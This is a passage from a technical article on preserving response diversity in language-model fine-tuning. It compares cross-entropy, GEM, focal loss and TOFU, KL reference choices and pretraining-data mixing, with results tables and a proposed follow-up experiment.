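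The same idea could bring the base model into the objective. Weighting KL from b and KL from s equally is equivalent to using a single reference proportional to √(b·s). In the eight-answer example, this would cut the inherited ratio between two equally good answers from 42:1 to 6.5:1. Soft Preference Learning, which does not use b, gives the same ratio at α/β = 2 only because b is uniform here. When b is not uniform, the blended reference would favor answers with higher probability under b.

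### Changing the SFT loss

Any change to the penalty or the reference has to work with the model that SFT produces. The standard SFT loss, cross-entropy, raises the probability of each token in the example and lowers every alternative until the model gives the example token a probability of 1. In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed a replacement called GEM, whose updates shrink sooner. Klypa and Cherednichenko later proved that GEM's update is the cross-entropy update calculated from a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities, with each one raised to the power 1/β and the results rescaled. This β is a setting of the loss, usually 0.7, and is unrelated to the KL penalty.

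Suppose a model gives the example token 90% and one alternative 10%. Cross-entropy pushes the example token up with a force of 0.10, the gap between its probability and 1. In the sharpened copy the token has 96%, so GEM pushes with a force of 0.04. At the optimum, the model matches the distribution of the examples with every probability raised to the power 0.7 and rescaled. If the demonstrations contained the eight answers in the same proportions as s, the GEM optimum would have 4.2 effective answers instead of 2.7.

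Simply adding an entropy bonus to cross-entropy works less well. In the GEM paper's tests, it raised the probability of tokens that didn't fit the context, and fragments of foreign words and code appeared in the middle of sentences.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with each loss on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from several models:

| | Cross-entropy | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy per token | 0.42 | 0.76 |
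| Chat win rate against GPT-4, one response (%) | 24.5 | 24.9 |
| Chat win rate, best of 32 responses (%) | 47.3 | 50.4 |
| HumanEval problems solved, one attempt (%) | 32.7 | 32.6 |
| HumanEval problems solved, 100 attempts (%) | 75.5 | 82.5 |
| Average loss on six benchmarks (points) | 1.5 | 0.3 |

Single responses were about equally good, but GEM did better whenever the model had many attempts. The best-of-32 result also matters for reward–KL comparisons, because both policies are at most 2.5 nats from their own SFT models, yet the one with the broader SFT model won more often.

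GEM's developers did compare spread with the base model. They gave the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B five worked examples in its prompt and sampled 32 responses to each of 100 questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, embedding distance was 14.2 for the base model, 13.9 after cross-entropy training and 15.4 after GEM. Two measures of wording gave the same order. The developers call the loss under cross-entropy significant, but it is only 2% to 3% on each metric, far less than the losses in the Olmo models. They acknowledge that the five examples may have narrowed the base model's responses. Training on responses from several models may also have kept the SFT model broad. GEM's responses were therefore more varied than the base model's with this particular prompt, but may not be more varied in general.

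In 2026, Klypa and Cherednichenko combined GEM with focal loss, an older method that gives more weight to examples the model predicts poorly. Their loss, TOFU, multiplies each GEM update by the focal weight, which at a typical setting is 1.22 for a token the model gives 10% probability and 0.03 for one it gives 90%. Training therefore concentrates on rare patterns in the data and mostly has little effect on what the model already predicts well.

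They tested it in the same experiments in which cross-entropy doubled the overlap between stories. The table averages the three models that certainly had no training after pretraining: Mistral 12B, OLMo-2 13B and Pythia 12B. Overlap is again measured by Self-BLEU, so a lower score means more variety, and quality is scored out of 5.

| | Story overlap | Story quality | Answer overlap | Answer quality |
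|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11.0 | 3.5 | 11.7 | 3.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 23.6 | 4.4 | 41.8 | 4.1 |
| Focal loss | 15.8 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 4.0 |
| GEM | 13.5 | 4.2 | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| TOFU | 11.8 | 4.3 | 19.5 | 3.9 |
| λ-PR | 3.9 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

For stories, TOFU kept almost all of the base model's variety in wording and most of the improvement in quality. For answers to short questions, it avoided about three-quarters of the increase in overlap. The loss in the last row was also designed for variety. Its outputs overlap least but are much worse than the base model's, so low overlap means little without a quality score. On NoveltyBench, where a classifier counts answers that differ in meaning, TOFU again did better than cross-entropy and GEM.

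Extra variety can make a single response less reliable. After fine-tuning on mathematics with TOFU, Qwen-2.5-Math-7B solved 88.0% of GSM8K problems at least once, compared with 81.7% with cross-entropy, but its average success rate per attempt was 46.8%, compared with 60.1% with cross-entropy. TOFU could still be a good choice if reinforcement learning follows and can reinforce the correct attempts, though it would often be a bad choice for a developer who releases the SFT model directly.

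### Mixing in pretraining data

InstructGPT's developers used a more direct way to keep a model near its pretrained state. They mixed 10% pretraining data into the SFT stage that produced the starting models for PPO, because this helped the later PPO training. In the main version of InstructGPT, they also kept training on pretraining text during PPO.

Raising the probability of pretraining text is the same as reducing KL(pretraining data‖π), so this method is better suited than the usual penalty to preserving rare material, although it acts on documents and not on responses to users. Ouyang and colleagues found that mixing in pretraining text reversed the losses on some benchmarks with little reduction in reward, and worked better than increasing β. These results concern abilities, so they do not show whether π's responses to a single prompt stayed as varied as the base model's.

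### Testing the SFT stage and the reference together

The experiments with GEM and TOFU stop before preference tuning, and those on β and the reference start after SFT, so it is uncertain whether variety saved during SFT survives preference tuning. Klypa and Cherednichenko leave the question open. In theory, variety among equally good answers should survive, because the optimum keeps the reference's ratio between them. If GEM reduced a ratio of 42 to 1 to about 14 to 1, an ideal optimizer would keep it at 14 to 1. But in the Instruct line of Olmo 3, DPO removed more than a third of the variety that the broader SFT stage had left.

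Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning one base model with cross-entropy and, separately, with GEM or TOFU, then running DPO from each SFT model with three references: the SFT model, the base model and a blend of the two. They could sample from the base model, both SFT models and the six DPO models for each β on the same prompts, and compare variety at equal quality. If variety depended mostly on the SFT loss, whatever the reference, developers should concentrate on SFT. If both SFT models produced equally little variety after DPO, a better SFT loss would not be enough. A model trained without an SFT stage, like RL-Zero, would be a useful comparison.
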